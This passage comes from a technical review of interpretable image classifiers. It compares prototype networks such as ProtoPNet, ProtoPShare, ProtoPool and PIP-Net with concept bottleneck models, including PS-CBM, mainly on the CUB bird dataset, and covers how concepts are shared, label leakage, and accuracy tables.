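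*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such models, lists three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: the final layer is a simple linear model, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes represent meaningful parts of the data. The first two follow from the design. The third is open to dispute. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) argues that the heat maps used to locate the parts are misleading. The 7.669 points are an exact part of the woodpecker's logit, but the claim that they come from its head depends on such a heat map.

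### How training ties a prototype to its class

Training has three stages. In the first, the final layer stays fixed while the convolutional layers and the prototypes change to minimise

cross-entropy + λ₁·Clst + λ₂·Sep.

Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for wrong classifications. Clst, the cluster cost, is the smallest squared distance between any patch of an image and any prototype of the image's class, averaged over the training images. Sep, the separation cost, is the negative of the same quantity computed with the prototypes of all other classes, so minimising it pushes patches away from those prototypes. Each prototype has a fixed weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class, so a sparrow patch that resembles a prototype of another species lowers the sparrow's logit.

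The second stage replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from the training images of its class, so that people can view it as part of a real photograph. The third stage adjusts the final weights, with a penalty that pulls those for other classes from −0.5 towards zero. Chen and colleagues wanted the model to rely less on arguments of the form "this is species A because it does not look like species B".

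Each ProtoPNet prototype is a patch from its own class, so its origin is class-specific. The separation cost encourages prototypes to activate only on their own class but doesn't guarantee it. For example, the red-cockaded woodpecker prototypes also activate on a red-bellied woodpecker. The prototypes' effect is only approximately class-specific, because every prototype in a traditional ProtoPNet slightly influences every class, according to *Beyond $L_2$* (2026).

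Chen and colleagues intended the separation cost and the negative weights to encourage each prototype to represent something characteristic of its own class and absent from others. After training, they found that most of the patches closest to each prototype came from that prototype's class. One prototype, for example, matched only the heads of black-footed albatrosses. Prototypes whose closest patches came from several classes usually showed background, and the model can remove them automatically.

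That rule also removes useful features. In *ProtoPShare*, Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020) inspected the prototypes that ProtoPNet's pruning removes and concluded that about 30 percent showed significant parts rather than background. A feature shared by several species has close matches in several classes, and the rule treats such matches as a sign of background.

### Two eye prototypes for two sparrows

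To represent a feature that several classes share, ProtoPNet needs one prototype per class. Rymarczyk and colleagues give the example of Henslow's sparrow and Lincoln's sparrow, which have separate prototypes for what looks like the same eye.

Suppose an eye patch has the same similarity score s for both prototypes. With the weights of the first training stage, each sparrow's logit gains s from its own prototype and loses 0.5s from the other's, a net gain of 0.5s. The logit of every other species falls by s. The eye therefore helps to separate the two sparrows from all other birds, but not from each other. The separation cost still pushes the patches of one sparrow away from the eye prototype of the other. As a result, prototypes that look alike to people can end up far apart in activation space. Rymarczyk and colleagues found such pairs in trained models, including two prototypes that both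 showed a bright belly with greyish wings, and they argue that this can make predictions unstable.

Duplicates can also hide a cancellation like that of the wheel between "bus" and "truck". Suppose a photograph of a Henslow's sparrow scores 4.0 on the Henslow's eye prototype and 3.6 on the Lincoln's one, and each class gives a final weight of 1 to its own prototypes and 0 to the rest. The eye then favors Henslow's sparrow over Lincoln's sparrow by only 0.4 points, but the list for Henslow's sparrow shows the full 4.0. The 0.4 could reflect a real difference between the species or just the particular photographs that supplied the two prototypes. A reader could find the cancellation by comparing the two species' lists, but the lists don't mark the two eyes as the same feature.

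### ProtoPShare: merging prototypes that respond alike

ProtoPShare starts from a trained ProtoPNet and merges its duplicates. Because similar prototypes can have distant vectors, Rymarczyk and colleagues compare the scores that the prototypes give to the training images. The similarity of prototypes p and p′ is

1 / Σ (g(p) − g(p′))²,

where the sum runs over all training images. Take three photographs on which one eye prototype scores 4.0, 0.5 and 3.0 and another scores 3.9, 0.6 and 3.1. The squared differences add up to 0.03, so the similarity is about 33. A wing prototype with scores of 1.0, 3.0 and 0.5 has a similarity of only 0.05 to the first eye. The distance between the vectors plays no direct part in this calculation. Two prototypes on opposite sides of a cluster of eye patches can be far from each other and still score every eye about equally.

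At each step, ProtoPShare finds the most similar pairs of prototypes, for example the top 5 percent, and deletes one from each pair. The class that loses its prototype uses the remaining one instead. The remaining prototype's final-layer weights become the sum of the two prototypes' weights. For example, if two sparrow species each have an eye prototype with a weight of about 1 for its own species and about 0 for all others, the remaining eye prototype has a weight of about 1 for both species. A short round of training then readjusts the final layer. The remaining prototype is still a patch from one species, but it now affects both classes.

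In one case, ProtoPShare merged 18 prototypes from 17 species into one, and all 18 seemed to show a belly brighter than the wings. To test the similarity measure, Rymarczyk and colleagues showed 57 people two pairs of prototypes at a time, one the most similar by scores and the other the closest by vector distance. People found the first pair more consistent in 195 of 285 answers and the second in 61, and were undecided in 29. This supports merging by scores rather than by distance. The researchers did not test whether people understood the classifier better after the merging.

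One weakness of the measure is that it uses the best score in each image and ignores where the match occurred. If every bird with a certain eye also had a certain beak, an eye prototype and a beak prototype could score similarly in every image and end up merged. For a similar reason, CRAFT can merge features that always appear together.

Rymarczyk and colleagues also prove that merging cannot change a prediction if the winning class was far enough ahead. They assume final weights of exactly 1 and 0. Each merged prototype can then lower the logit of the correct class, or raise that of another class, by at most

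log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)),

where δ lies between 0 and 1 and helps to set how close the merged vectors must be. The bound is never more than 0.81. But the proof requires the two vectors to be close together compared with their distance from the image patches. It doesn't cover pairs that respond alike from far apart, which are the ones the new measure was meant to find.

The most direct test of sharing compares models with the same backbone (the convolutional network that supplies the patch vectors) and the same number of prototypes. Rymarczyk and colleagues compared three such models on CUB. The first was a ProtoPNet with a few prototypes per class. The second had a small set of prototypes connected to all classes from the start and was trained with cross-entropy alone. The third was ProtoPShare, which started with 2,000 prototypes and merged them until it had as many as the other two.

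| Backbone | Prototypes | ProtoPNet | Shared from the start | ProtoPShare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 400 | 72.6% | 68.3% | 74.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 1,000 | 71.5% | 69.4% | 73.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 1,000 | 46.2% | 37.6% | 74.7% |
| DenseNet-161 | 600 | 70.8% | 68.2% | 76.5% |

ProtoPShare had the highest accuracy with every backbone, and the version that shared prototypes from the start had the lowest, so sharing alone didn't help. The models that began with class-specific prototypes and merged them later did better, perhaps because the cluster and separation losses guide early training more. Starting with more prototypes could also explain part of the gain. Readjusting only the final layer after each merge mattered too. With ResNet-34, retraining more of the network gave an accuracy of 66 percent or less.

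### ProtoPool: choosing prototypes from a common pool

ProtoPShare has to train a full ProtoPNet before it can merge prototypes. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) introduced ProtoPool, which removes this step by learning the prototypes and their assignment to classes at the same time.

For CUB, the pool contains 202 prototypes, and each of the 200 species has ten slots to fill from it. A slot is a list of 202 probabilities, one for each prototype, which start out equal. By the end of training, one of them should be close to 1. Simply picking the largest would not work during training, because a small change in the probabilities usually leaves the choice as it was, and training needs to know in which direction to adjust them. ProtoPool instead uses the Gumbel-Softmax formula,

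yᵢ = exp((qᵢ + ηᵢ)/τ) / Σₘ exp((qₘ + ηₘ)/τ),

where q holds the learned values for the slot, η is random noise that lets the slot try different prototypes, and τ is called the temperature. A low temperature makes the choice sharper. For two prototypes with values of 0.6 and 0.4 and no noise, the first gets a share of 0.55 when τ is 1 and 0.88 when τ is 0.1.

A class could still fill all ten slots with the same prototype, so ProtoPool adds a penalty for overlap between the slots of one class. With the full method, a ResNet-50 reached 85.5 percent accuracy on CUB. Accuracy fell to 82.4 percent without the penalty, 80.3 percent without Gumbel-Softmax, and 65.1 percent without either. How classes choose their prototypes evidently affects accuracy a great deal, which fits the poor results of the simpler sharing scheme in the ProtoPShare experiments.

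The final-layer weights start at 1 between a class and its slots and at 0 elsewhere. A prototype in the slots of two species therefore starts with the same weight for both and cannot be used to tell them apart. In an example from Rymarczyk and colleagues, the prothonotary warbler and Wilson's warbler share four prototypes related to yellow feathers. Each species also has three prototypes of its own, which correspond to heads and wing feathers, and the model has to use these to distinguish the two. ProtoPool also projects a shared prototype onto the nearest patch from any of the classes that use it, so the patch does not have to come from a class chosen in advance.

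It is less clear how many classes share each prototype in ProtoPool. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models, Rymarczyk and colleagues report that most prototypes are shared by five classes and some by more than thirty, with little variation between five training runs. They also report an average of 2.73 classes per prototype, which is hard to reconcile with the design. Each car model has ten slots to fill from a pool of 195 prototypes. If each model filled its slots with ten different prototypes, a prototype would be used by about ten models on average.

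ProtoPool also changes the similarity score. It subtracts a prototype's average similarity over the whole image from its maximum, which favours prototypes that match one small area. Forty Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rated how salient the highlighted features were on a scale from 1 to 5. ProtoPool averaged 3.66 with the new score and 2.85 with ProtoPNet's. Both versions shared prototypes, so the improvement came from the score and is not evidence for or against sharing.

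### PIP-Net: learning prototypes before classes

In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) criticise the earlier models for assuming that images of the same class contain the same prototypes. In their toy dataset of clipart pictures, one class contains pictures with a sun or a dog, and the other contains pictures with neither. A model that only has to find something common to the first class can learn a single prototype for both the sun and the dog. Tying prototypes to classes can thus split one feature into several prototypes when several classes have it, and can also combine different features into one prototype when they occur in the same class.

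PIP-Net does not assign prototypes to classes. Each channel of the last convolutional layer is a potential prototype, and a softmax over the channels at each position makes the values there add up to 1. Ideally, one channel is close to 1 and the others close to 0, so that every patch belongs to one prototype. A prototype's presence score is the highest value of its channel anywhere in the image.

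The first phase of training uses no class labels. It creates two versions of an image, for example with different colours or brightness, and rewards the network for assigning matching patches to the same prototype. If z and z′ are the lists of channel values for a patch in the two versions, the loss is −log(z·z′), averaged over all patches. A patch's loss is 0 when the network assigns it entirely to the same prototype in both versions, and 0.69 when it splits the patch equally between the same two prototypes in both. The network could reduce this loss to zero by assigning every patch in every image to the same prototype, so a second term requires each prototype to appear somewhere in every batch of images.

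The second phase adds the class labels and trains a final layer whose weights cannot be negative. As in ProtoPNet, the logit oₖ of class k is a weighted sum of the prototypes' scores. During training, PIP-Net replaces oₖ with log(oₖ² + 1), which reduces the benefit of large scores and helps drive unneeded weights to zero. As *Beyond $L_2$* points out, the prototypes with a non-zero weight for the predicted class give its exact score. An explanation therefore doesn't have to leave out small influences, as one from ProtoPNet does. According to *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), the label-free losses also work for images with several labels because they do not depend on class assignments.

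The weights allow a rough estimate of how many classes share each prototype. *Supplementary material for PIP-Net* (Nauta et al., 2023) reports that training with the ConvNeXt-tiny backbone starts with 768 prototypes. With 200 bird species, there are 153,600 weights, of which 99.3 percent are zero after training. About 1,100 positive weights remain for the 495 prototypes still in use, so each species uses five or six prototypes on average, and each prototype serves about two species. The same calculation for ResNet-50, with 731 prototypes, gives fewer than two species per prototype. PIP-Net permits any amount of sharing, but because its training favors few nonzero weights, many prototypes serve only one or two species.

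Some prototype models can therefore share prototypes between classes. ProtoPNet cannot, and it also requires a fixed number of prototypes for each class. ProtoPool fixes the number of slots but lets classes share the prototypes in them, and PIP-Net fixes only an upper limit on the total number of prototypes. PIP-Net has also worked outside narrow domains such as birds and cars. On PartImageNet, a set of 158 ImageNet classes with labelled parts, it reached 85 percent accuracy with 262 prototypes, whereas a model with ten prototypes per class would have needed 1,580. An ordinary ConvNeXt reached 91 percent accuracy.

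### Accuracy on the bird dataset

The published accuracies for CUB come from different backbones, some pretrained on ImageNet and others on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals. The table also includes TesNet, a relative of ProtoPNet that gives each class ten prototypes of its own and makes them more distinct from one another.

| Model | Backbone | Earlier training | Prototypes | Accuracy |
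|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-34 | ImageNet | 1,655 | 79.5% |
| TesNet | ResNet-34 | ImageNet | 2,000 | 82.7% |
| ProtoPShare | ResNet-34 | ImageNet | 400 | 74.7% |
| ProtoPool | ResNet-34 | ImageNet | 202 | 80.3% |
| ProtoPool | ResNet-50 | iNaturalist | 202 | 85.5% |
| PIP-Net | ResNet-50 | iNaturalist | 731 | 82.0% |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt-tiny | iNaturalist | 495 | 84.3% |

The four ResNet-34 results are roughly comparable with one another, as are the two ResNet-50 results. The gap between ProtoPNet's 79.5 percent and PIP-Net's 84.3 percent is weak evidence about the effect of sharing, because the backbone and its pretraining also changed. ProtoPool gained 5.2 points when it switched from a ResNet-34 to a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist, while keeping the same number of prototypes. Cropping also affects accuracy. Chen and colleagues report that ProtoPNet with a VGG-19 backbone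 reached 78.0 percent on images cropped to the bird and 72.7 percent on full images.

With ResNet-34, ProtoPShare merged 2,000 prototypes into 400 and was nearly five points less accurate than the much larger ProtoPNet, though more accurate than a ProtoPNet of its own size. ProtoPool did slightly better than the larger ProtoPNet with about an eighth of the prototypes, so sharing need not reduce accuracy. But TesNet, whose prototypes each belong to a single class, had the best ResNet-34 result and also led on Stanford Cars, with 92.6 percent against ProtoPool's 89.3. Rymarczyk and colleagues suggest that TesNet's more distinct prototypes may be the reason. With ResNet-50, PIP-Net was 3.5 points less accurate than ProtoPool despite using more than three times as many prototypes, so a larger shared set doesn't guarantee higher accuracy.

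### Similar classes and shorter explanations

Shared prototypes show which classes the model treats as similar. Rymarczyk and colleagues draw a graph in which each class is a point and the strength of each line shows how many prototypes two classes share. ProtoPNet has no such links between classes. In their ProtoPShare model for cars, the Audi S5 Coupe shares four prototypes with the Audi S5 Convertible and none with the Acura RL Sedan.

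One ProtoPool prototype, which seems to show a convex tailgate, is shared by nine car models, most of them luxury cars but one the Fiat 500. Someone investigating why the network confuses two cars could start with the prototypes those cars share. But the number of shared prototypes is only a rough guide, because it doesn't account for how often each prototype is active or how large its weights are.

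Sharing reduces the number of prototypes in the whole model, but it doesn't necessarily shorten the explanation of one prediction. A species in ProtoPool can have up to ten prototypes, as many as in ProtoPNet. PIP-Net's explanations are short mainly because its weights are sparse. Nauta and colleagues counted the prototypes that were present in an image and had a non-zero weight for any species. PIP-Net with ConvNeXt-tiny had 10 on average, 4 of which counted towards the predicted species. They put the corresponding total over all classes at 202 for ProtoPool and 2,000 for ProtoPNet. A reader of a PIP-Net explanation can therefore also check the evidence for rival species, which is impractical with 2,000 prototypes.

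### Whether a shared prototype is still one concept

A small set of prototypes is of little use if each one stands for several unrelated things. Nauta and colleagues tested for this using CUB's annotations, which mark the centres of body parts such as eyes and wings. For each prototype, they took the ten images with the highest scores and calculated the fraction in which the matching patch contained the centre of the same part. They call this fraction purity.

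| Model | Backbone | Purity on test images |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | ResNet | 0.46 |
| ProtoPShare | ResNet | 0.43 |
| ProtoPool | ResNet | 0.36 |
| PIP-Net, label-free phase only | ResNet | 0.29 |
| PIP-Net, full training | ResNet | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net, label-free phase only | ConvNeXt | 0.60 |
| PIP-Net, full training | ConvNeXt | 0.93 |

Among the older models, those with fewer prototypes had lower purity. Nauta and colleagues connect this with the problem of the sun and the dog, since a model with fewer prototypes is more likely to use one prototype for several things. ProtoPShare's purity was only slightly lower than ProtoPNet's, which would be expected if most of its merges joined prototypes that showed the same part. ProtoPool's purity was further below ProtoPNet's. However, these are differences between averages, and purity varied widely within each model, with a standard deviation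 across prototypes of about 0.2 for all three.

PIP-Net had higher purity than ProtoPNet with the same type of backbone, so prototypes need not belong to single classes to match consistent parts. With a ResNet, PIP-Net's purity was 0.29 after the label-free phase alone, lower than ProtoPNet's, and training with class labels raised it to 0.65. The labels evidently helped PIP-Net find consistent parts even though no prototype had an assigned class. Changing the backbone to ConvNeXt raised purity further, by almost the same amount.

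Purity can also be low for a concept that appears on different body parts, even if people could easily recognise it. A prototype for yellow feathers, for example, may match the head of one bird and the belly of another. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge this problem for colours. Different species are especially likely to share features such as colour, like the yellow feathers of ProtoPool's two warblers, so some of ProtoPool's lower purity may come from sensible sharing. High purity doesn't guarantee that a prototype is clear, either. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which builds on PIP-Net, reports that users often find prototypes in its explanations that do not represent a clear concept.

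## Concept bottleneck models with per-class, shared and partly shared concepts

Prototype networks learn features from images, and people then have to work out what each feature shows. In a concept bottleneck model, people name the concepts first, and the network must predict them before predicting the class. One concept, such as "black wings", can then apply to every species that has them. But the network learns this concept from its training labels. With the usual labels for CUB, the bird dataset on which researchers test most of these models, the network can predict wing colour from the species instead of from the wings.

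### Named attributes between image and species

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits a classifier into two parts. A network g turns the image x into concept scores, and a second model f computes the class from those scores alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). For CUB, g is an Inception-v3 network with 112 outputs, one for each attribute, such as a particular wing colour or beak shape, and f is a single linear layer. The logit of a species is therefore a weighted sum of the 112 concept scores plus a constant.

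There are three ways to train the two parts. Independent training fits f to the true concept labels, and sequential training fits it to the predictions of g. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

species loss + λ·(sum of the concept losses),

with λ = 0.01 for CUB. The error in naming the species was 24.0 percent with independent training, 24.3 percent with sequential training and 19.9 percent with joint training, compared with 17.5 percent for an ordinary network. All three bottleneck models got only about 3 percent of the concept labels wrong.

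The bottleneck also lets users correct the model. If the model predicts the wrong wing colour, a user can enter the right one and see how the predicted species changes. On CUB, simulated corrections improved accuracy substantially, but only after several groups of attributes had the right values.

These concepts are shared by design. Each attribute has one unit, the final layer connects that unit to every species, and Koh and colleagues kept only attributes that belong to at least ten species. To test whether sharing helps, they pasted the birds onto new backgrounds. Each species had its own type of background during training, and they shuffled the pairing of species and backgrounds at test time. The ordinary network's error was 62.7 percent and the joint bottleneck model's was 48.2 percent. Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to sharing, because an attribute found in many species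 appears with many backgrounds and so is less correlated with any one of them.

### One set of attributes for every image of a species

CUB contains 11,788 photographs, and for each one a single crowdworker judged 312 attributes. The workers were not bird experts, and one might call a belly red while another called it rufous (reddish brown). Koh and colleagues reduced this noise by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs have the label "black wings", every crow photograph gets it. They then removed attributes that fewer than ten species had after the vote, which left 112.

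*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) calls such labels class-level. It contrasts them with the labels of a knee X-ray dataset, where two X-rays with the same arthritis grade can have different concepts. Koh and colleagues knew their rule had exceptions, such as hidden body parts and species whose males and females look different, but considered the approximation mostly true.

After the vote, the concept vector c of an image depends only on its species y:

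c = h(y),

where h is a table with one row of 112 zeros and ones per species. A network can therefore predict the concepts by recognising the species and reading off its row. As Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, point out, a network that always recognises the species can reach 100 percent concept accuracy this way without examining a single attribute.

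The shortcut works even for a network that makes mistakes. Suppose it recognises the species in 80 percent of images and otherwise predicts a similar species with 90 percent of the same concept labels. Its concept accuracy is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98, slightly higher than Koh and colleagues' models achieve. High concept accuracy on CUB is therefore no evidence that a network predicts beak concepts from the beak itself.

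Saralajew and colleagues compared the class-level labels with the crowdworkers' original judgments of each image. The two agreed in about 82 percent of cases, and in 84 percent when only judgments marked as certain were counted. A network that reported exactly what the workers saw would therefore score about 82 percent against the class-level labels, far below the 95 percent or more that networks usually score. In nearly two-thirds of the disagreements, the worker had seen an attribute that the vote had removed.

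The original judgments also contain too little information to explain how well bottleneck models recognise species. Saralajew and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier to name the species from these judgments alone, and the best was right for 37.5 percent of the test images. Bottleneck models often exceed 70 percent. A model could legitimately do better than the classifiers because an image can contain finer evidence than noisy yes-or-no answers, but the class-level labels also give bottleneck models an easy way to pass information about the species through the concept scores.

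### Correlated concepts

In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) found that a model trained on CUB still predicted three bill attributes with high confidence after they removed the bill from a photograph, and two of the three after they removed the whole head. If the model recognised bills, removing the bill should have changed these predictions.

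A network can infer such answers from other attributes that usually occur with the missing one. For each pair of concepts, Heidemann and colleagues divided the test images into those with both concepts or neither and those with exactly one. A network that recognised each concept separately should be about equally accurate on both groups. On CUB, accuracy on images with exactly one of the two concepts fell as the correlation between the concepts rose. Of about 5,100 pairs, 119 had a correlation of at least 0.6.

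Researchers cannot set the correlation between concepts in bird photographs, so Heidemann and colleagues also generated images of two to four solid shapes and trained networks to predict which of six kinds were present. In one dataset, a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles) always appeared together. On new images where the shapes varied independently, the network recognised the torus with 99.5 percent accuracy and the icosphere with 43.1 percent. It had learned one concept and used it for both. In datasets with weaker correlations, accuracy on the icosphere started to fall when the correlation reached about 0.9, or at a lower correlation when there was less training data. A test set with the same correlation as the training set did not reveal the problem.

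A correlation between two concepts can also lower accuracy on a third. When cubes and tori always appeared together, accuracy on cylinders fell to 77.2 percent, although cylinders had no correlation with either. Using a separate network for each concept raised it by 21.1 points. Heidemann and colleagues suspect that cubes and cylinders share some features, which the network fails to learn when it can identify cubes by the tori next to them. Giving more weight to training images with only one of two correlated shapes also helped. At a correlation of 0.94, it raised accuracy on the icosphere from 71.9 to 80.6 percent.

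These results suggest a problem for concepts that belong to one class. If two concepts occur only in the same class and the labels are class-level, both have the same label on every image. Their correlation is then exactly 1, and the network can't learn from the labels which is which. The octagonal shape and the word "stop" are such a pair in a dataset of German traffic signs that Heidemann and colleagues examined. Concepts shared by several classes can avoid this problem if they occur in different combinations.

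### Evidence from the wrong part of the bird

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) define a concept's local region as the smallest part of the input needed to judge it, such as the tail for "tail colour". They blacked out either a concept's own region or that of an unrelated concept, and measured the average change in the first concept's score on a scale from 0 to 1.

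| Model and dataset | Own region covered | Unrelated region covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck model, CUB | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free CBM, CUB | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Ordinary bottleneck model, COCO | 0.144 | 0.095 |

On CUB, covering the tail affected the tail concepts barely more than covering another part did. The difference was larger on COCO, where the concepts are whole objects such as bowls and spoons. This may be because objects vary more freely between photographs than the parts of a bird do, but the two datasets also differ in other ways.

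Raman and colleagues also give a bound on how well a network can infer a concept without looking at it. Suppose it knows s other concepts, each of which has a value that occurs with probability at least β and predicts the missing concept with an error of at most α. The network can then infer the missing concept with an error of at most

α + (1 − β)ˢ.

If the s concepts are independent, the second term is the probability that none of them has its informative value. With s = 10, β = 0.3 and α = 0.05, the bound is about 0.08.

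More varied combinations of concepts make such inferences less reliable. Raman and colleagues found that when the training set contained more combinations, concept scores varied less between images with the same true label. When concepts are labelled by class, CUB has at most 200 combinations, one per species.

A network can depend on the wrong region even when the concepts in its training data are uncorrelated. Raman and colleagues also trained networks on drawings in which each position held a triangle or a square, independently of the others. Networks with seven layers identified every shape correctly, but changes outside a shape's region could shift its score by more than 0.9. These were the most damaging changes the researchers could find, and ordinary images are unlikely to contain them.

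To isolate the effect of the labels, Saralajew and colleagues trained the same network separately on class-level labels and on the original judgments. Each concept score comes from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so they could check whether the highest-scoring patch was near the right body part.

| Concepts about | Class-level labels | Labels for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
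| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |

With class-level labels, the network often used the head to predict the colour of the wings or the belly, because the head is a good clue to the species. Labels for each image reduced this considerably, although the network still rarely located tails. Changing the model can also help. *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes a bottleneck model built from part prototypes, which scored on average 40.2 points higher than the ordinary bottleneck model on a measure of whether concepts depend on the right parts.

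### Lists for each class and common pools

Few datasets have attribute labels like those of CUB, so newer bottleneck models get their concepts from language models or from the images. In *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) divide these bottleneck models by whether each class has its own list of concepts.

LaBo and VLG-CBM use a separate list of concepts for each class. In LaBo, a language model writes descriptions of each class, and the method selects a fixed number of them per class. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) varies this number in its comparisons. VLG-CBM also uses concepts written for each class, but checks them against the images with a vision-language model.

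Label-free CBM and DN-CBM each use a single pool of concepts for all classes. Label-free CBM prompts GPT-3 about each class, then combines the resulting concepts and removes duplicates. DN-CBM finds 8,192 concepts with a sparse autoencoder and names them afterwards.

Zhao and colleagues object to giving each class a separate list of concepts because the lists repeat concepts. For example, "a tail" appears once for dogs and again for horses, much as ProtoPNet stores two eye prototypes for two sparrows. This repetition makes the model larger and, in their view, may let information about the class leak into the concepts. They also object to a common pool of concepts because unrelated classes have to use the same ones, so "hooves" can affect an airplane's score.

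A common pool makes "hooves" available to the airplane class, but the final layer can give it a weight of zero, which weakens the second objection. Whether irrelevant concepts interfere therefore depends on how training sets the weights as well as on which classes share the pool. Separate lists don't guarantee a clear explanation either. For one bird photograph, none of LaBo's top five concepts contributed more than 0.02 to the score, while its other concepts together contributed 4.12. DN-CBM's top five for the same photograph included "Worcestershire" and "Alexa". Zhao and colleagues found that VLG-CBM, which also has separate lists, concentrated the score on a few concepts.

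### How PS-CBM merges concepts

Zhao and colleagues' model, PS-CBM, starts with a list of concepts for each class and merges concepts that behave alike. GPT-4o writes each list from the class name and a few varied photographs of the class. The method records each concept's classes in a class set C, then proceeds in four steps.

PS-CBM filters each class's concepts with CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned images. CLIP turns images and phrases into vectors that can be compared. The affinity A of an image and a concept is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. PS-CBM keeps a concept if its four highest affinities with images of its class average more than 0.20.

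PS-CBM merges concepts that have similar activation patterns. A concept's activation pattern consists of its affinities with all the training images, and two concepts count as similar if the cosine similarity between their patterns exceeds a threshold between 0.9996 and 0.9999. PS-CBM keeps the concept with the largest number of similar neighbours, deletes those neighbours, and repeats the procedure with the remaining concepts. Each kept concept adds the classes of its deleted neighbours to its own.

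The threshold has to be extremely high because CLIP's affinities are all positive and vary little. For example, one concept might have affinities of 0.25, 0.24, 0.18 and 0.17 with four images, and another might have affinities of 0.17, 0.18, 0.24 and 0.25 with the same images. The two concepts rank the images in opposite orders, yet the cosine between their patterns is 0.945. Even two patterns that differ by only 0.01 on each image can fall below the threshold.

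Merging concepts by activation pattern resembles ProtoPShare's merging of prototypes by their scores, but here the patterns also depend on how the concepts are worded. If the lists for airplanes and horses both contain "a tail", CLIP produces the same vector for it in both cases, so the two entries become one concept even though the tails look different.

A concept is exclusive if only one class remains in its class set. PS-CBM keeps at most K exclusive concepts per class. Zhao and colleagues tried K from 0 to 8.

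For an image of class y, PS-CBM labels a concept present if y belongs to the concept's class set and the affinity exceeds 0.20, and absent otherwise. A layer on top of a fixed image encoder learns to predict these labels, and a final linear layer then learns to compute the class from the predictions. A penalty pushes many of the final layer's weights towards zero.

On CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes of animals and vehicles, PS-CBM assigned "hooves" to both deer and horses, "headlights" to both cars and trucks, and "a beak" only to birds.

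### A visible tail with the label "absent"

The labelling rule corrects one error of the majority vote. If a dog's tail is outside the picture, a low affinity can give the image the label "absent", whereas a class-level label would still say "present". But the rule creates an error for classes that are not in the concept's class set. Suppose the class set of "a tail" contains dogs and horses but not cats:

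| Photograph | Affinity with "a tail" | In the class set | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, tail visible | 0.24 | Yes | Present |
| Dog, tail hidden | 0.17 | Yes | Absent |
| Cat, tail visible | 0.24 | No | Absent |

If the network gives the cat's tail a probability of 0.9, the loss for this label is −log 0.1, or 2.30. If it gives a probability of 0.1, the loss is 0.11. For the dog with a visible tail, the losses are reversed. When the two tails look the same, the network can keep both losses low only by recognising the animal. The concept then stands for "a tail on a dog or a horse", so its name is misleading.

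Correcting such a concept can make the prediction worse. If a user sees the cat's tail and changes the score to "present", the final layer gets a value that it received mostly for dogs and horses during training.

Merging solves the problem only if the cat's list contains a concept with nearly the same activation pattern. On CIFAR-10, PS-CBM kept "a tail", "long tail" and "wagging tail" as three concepts. If an animal class is assigned only one of them, its images are labeled "absent" for the other two, whatever the photograph shows. GPT-4o's choice of phrase therefore partly determines whether a concept can be active on a class. The class set does not restrict the concept's effect in the same way, because the final layer can connect any concept to any class.

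### Accuracy and the number of concepts

Zhao and colleagues introduce concept-efficient accuracy (CEA) to compare models with different numbers of concepts. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* had used an earlier efficiency measure, which they criticise for having no clear upper limit and for depending on how the concepts are written. For a model with accuracy ACC and m concepts,

CEA = ACC / (logₖ m)^β, with k = ⌈log₂ l⌉,

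where l is the number of classes and β, set to 0.25, controls the penalty for extra concepts. The number k is the smallest number of yes-or-no answers that can distinguish l classes. CUB has 200 species, so k is 8. With 512 concepts, log₈ 512 is 3, and an accuracy of 70.1 percent gives a CEA of 70.1/3^0.25, or 53.3 percent. At the same accuracy, 8,192 concepts would give 48.6 percent.

The measure rewards short lists whether or not people can understand them. For example, eight arbitrary yes-or-no codes that together spelled out each species' number would receive no penalty.

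Zhao and colleagues ran all the models with the same data split and the same image encoder, CLIP RN50. The concept counts are averages over eleven datasets.

| Model | Concepts | Average number | CUB accuracy | CUB CEA | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet CEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | Per class | 7,900 | 66.8% | 46.1% | 72.1% | 49.0% |
| VLG-CBM | Per class | 732 | 68.0% | 51.0% | 65.7% | 47.6% |
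| Label-free CBM | Common pool | 718 | 58.6% | 45.7% | 67.5% | 48.8% |
| DN-CBM | Common pool | 8,192 | 66.6% | 46.2% | 73.1% | 52.0% |
| PS-CBM | Partly shared | 545 | 70.1% | 53.3% | 74.0% | 54.6% |

Neither separate lists nor common pools are consistently more accurate. VLG-CBM was more accurate than both models with common pools on CUB, and DN-CBM was more accurate than both models with separate lists on ImageNet. PS-CBM was the most accurate on both datasets and used the fewest concepts on average, but it also gets its concepts and labels differently. It was also more accurate than a linear classifier trained directly on the encoder's output, which reached 67.4 percent on CUB and 72.6 percent on ImageNet. The bottleneck cannot add information about a new image, so the gain must come from training. One possible source is the concept labels, which Zhao and colleagues made with a different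 CLIP encoder.

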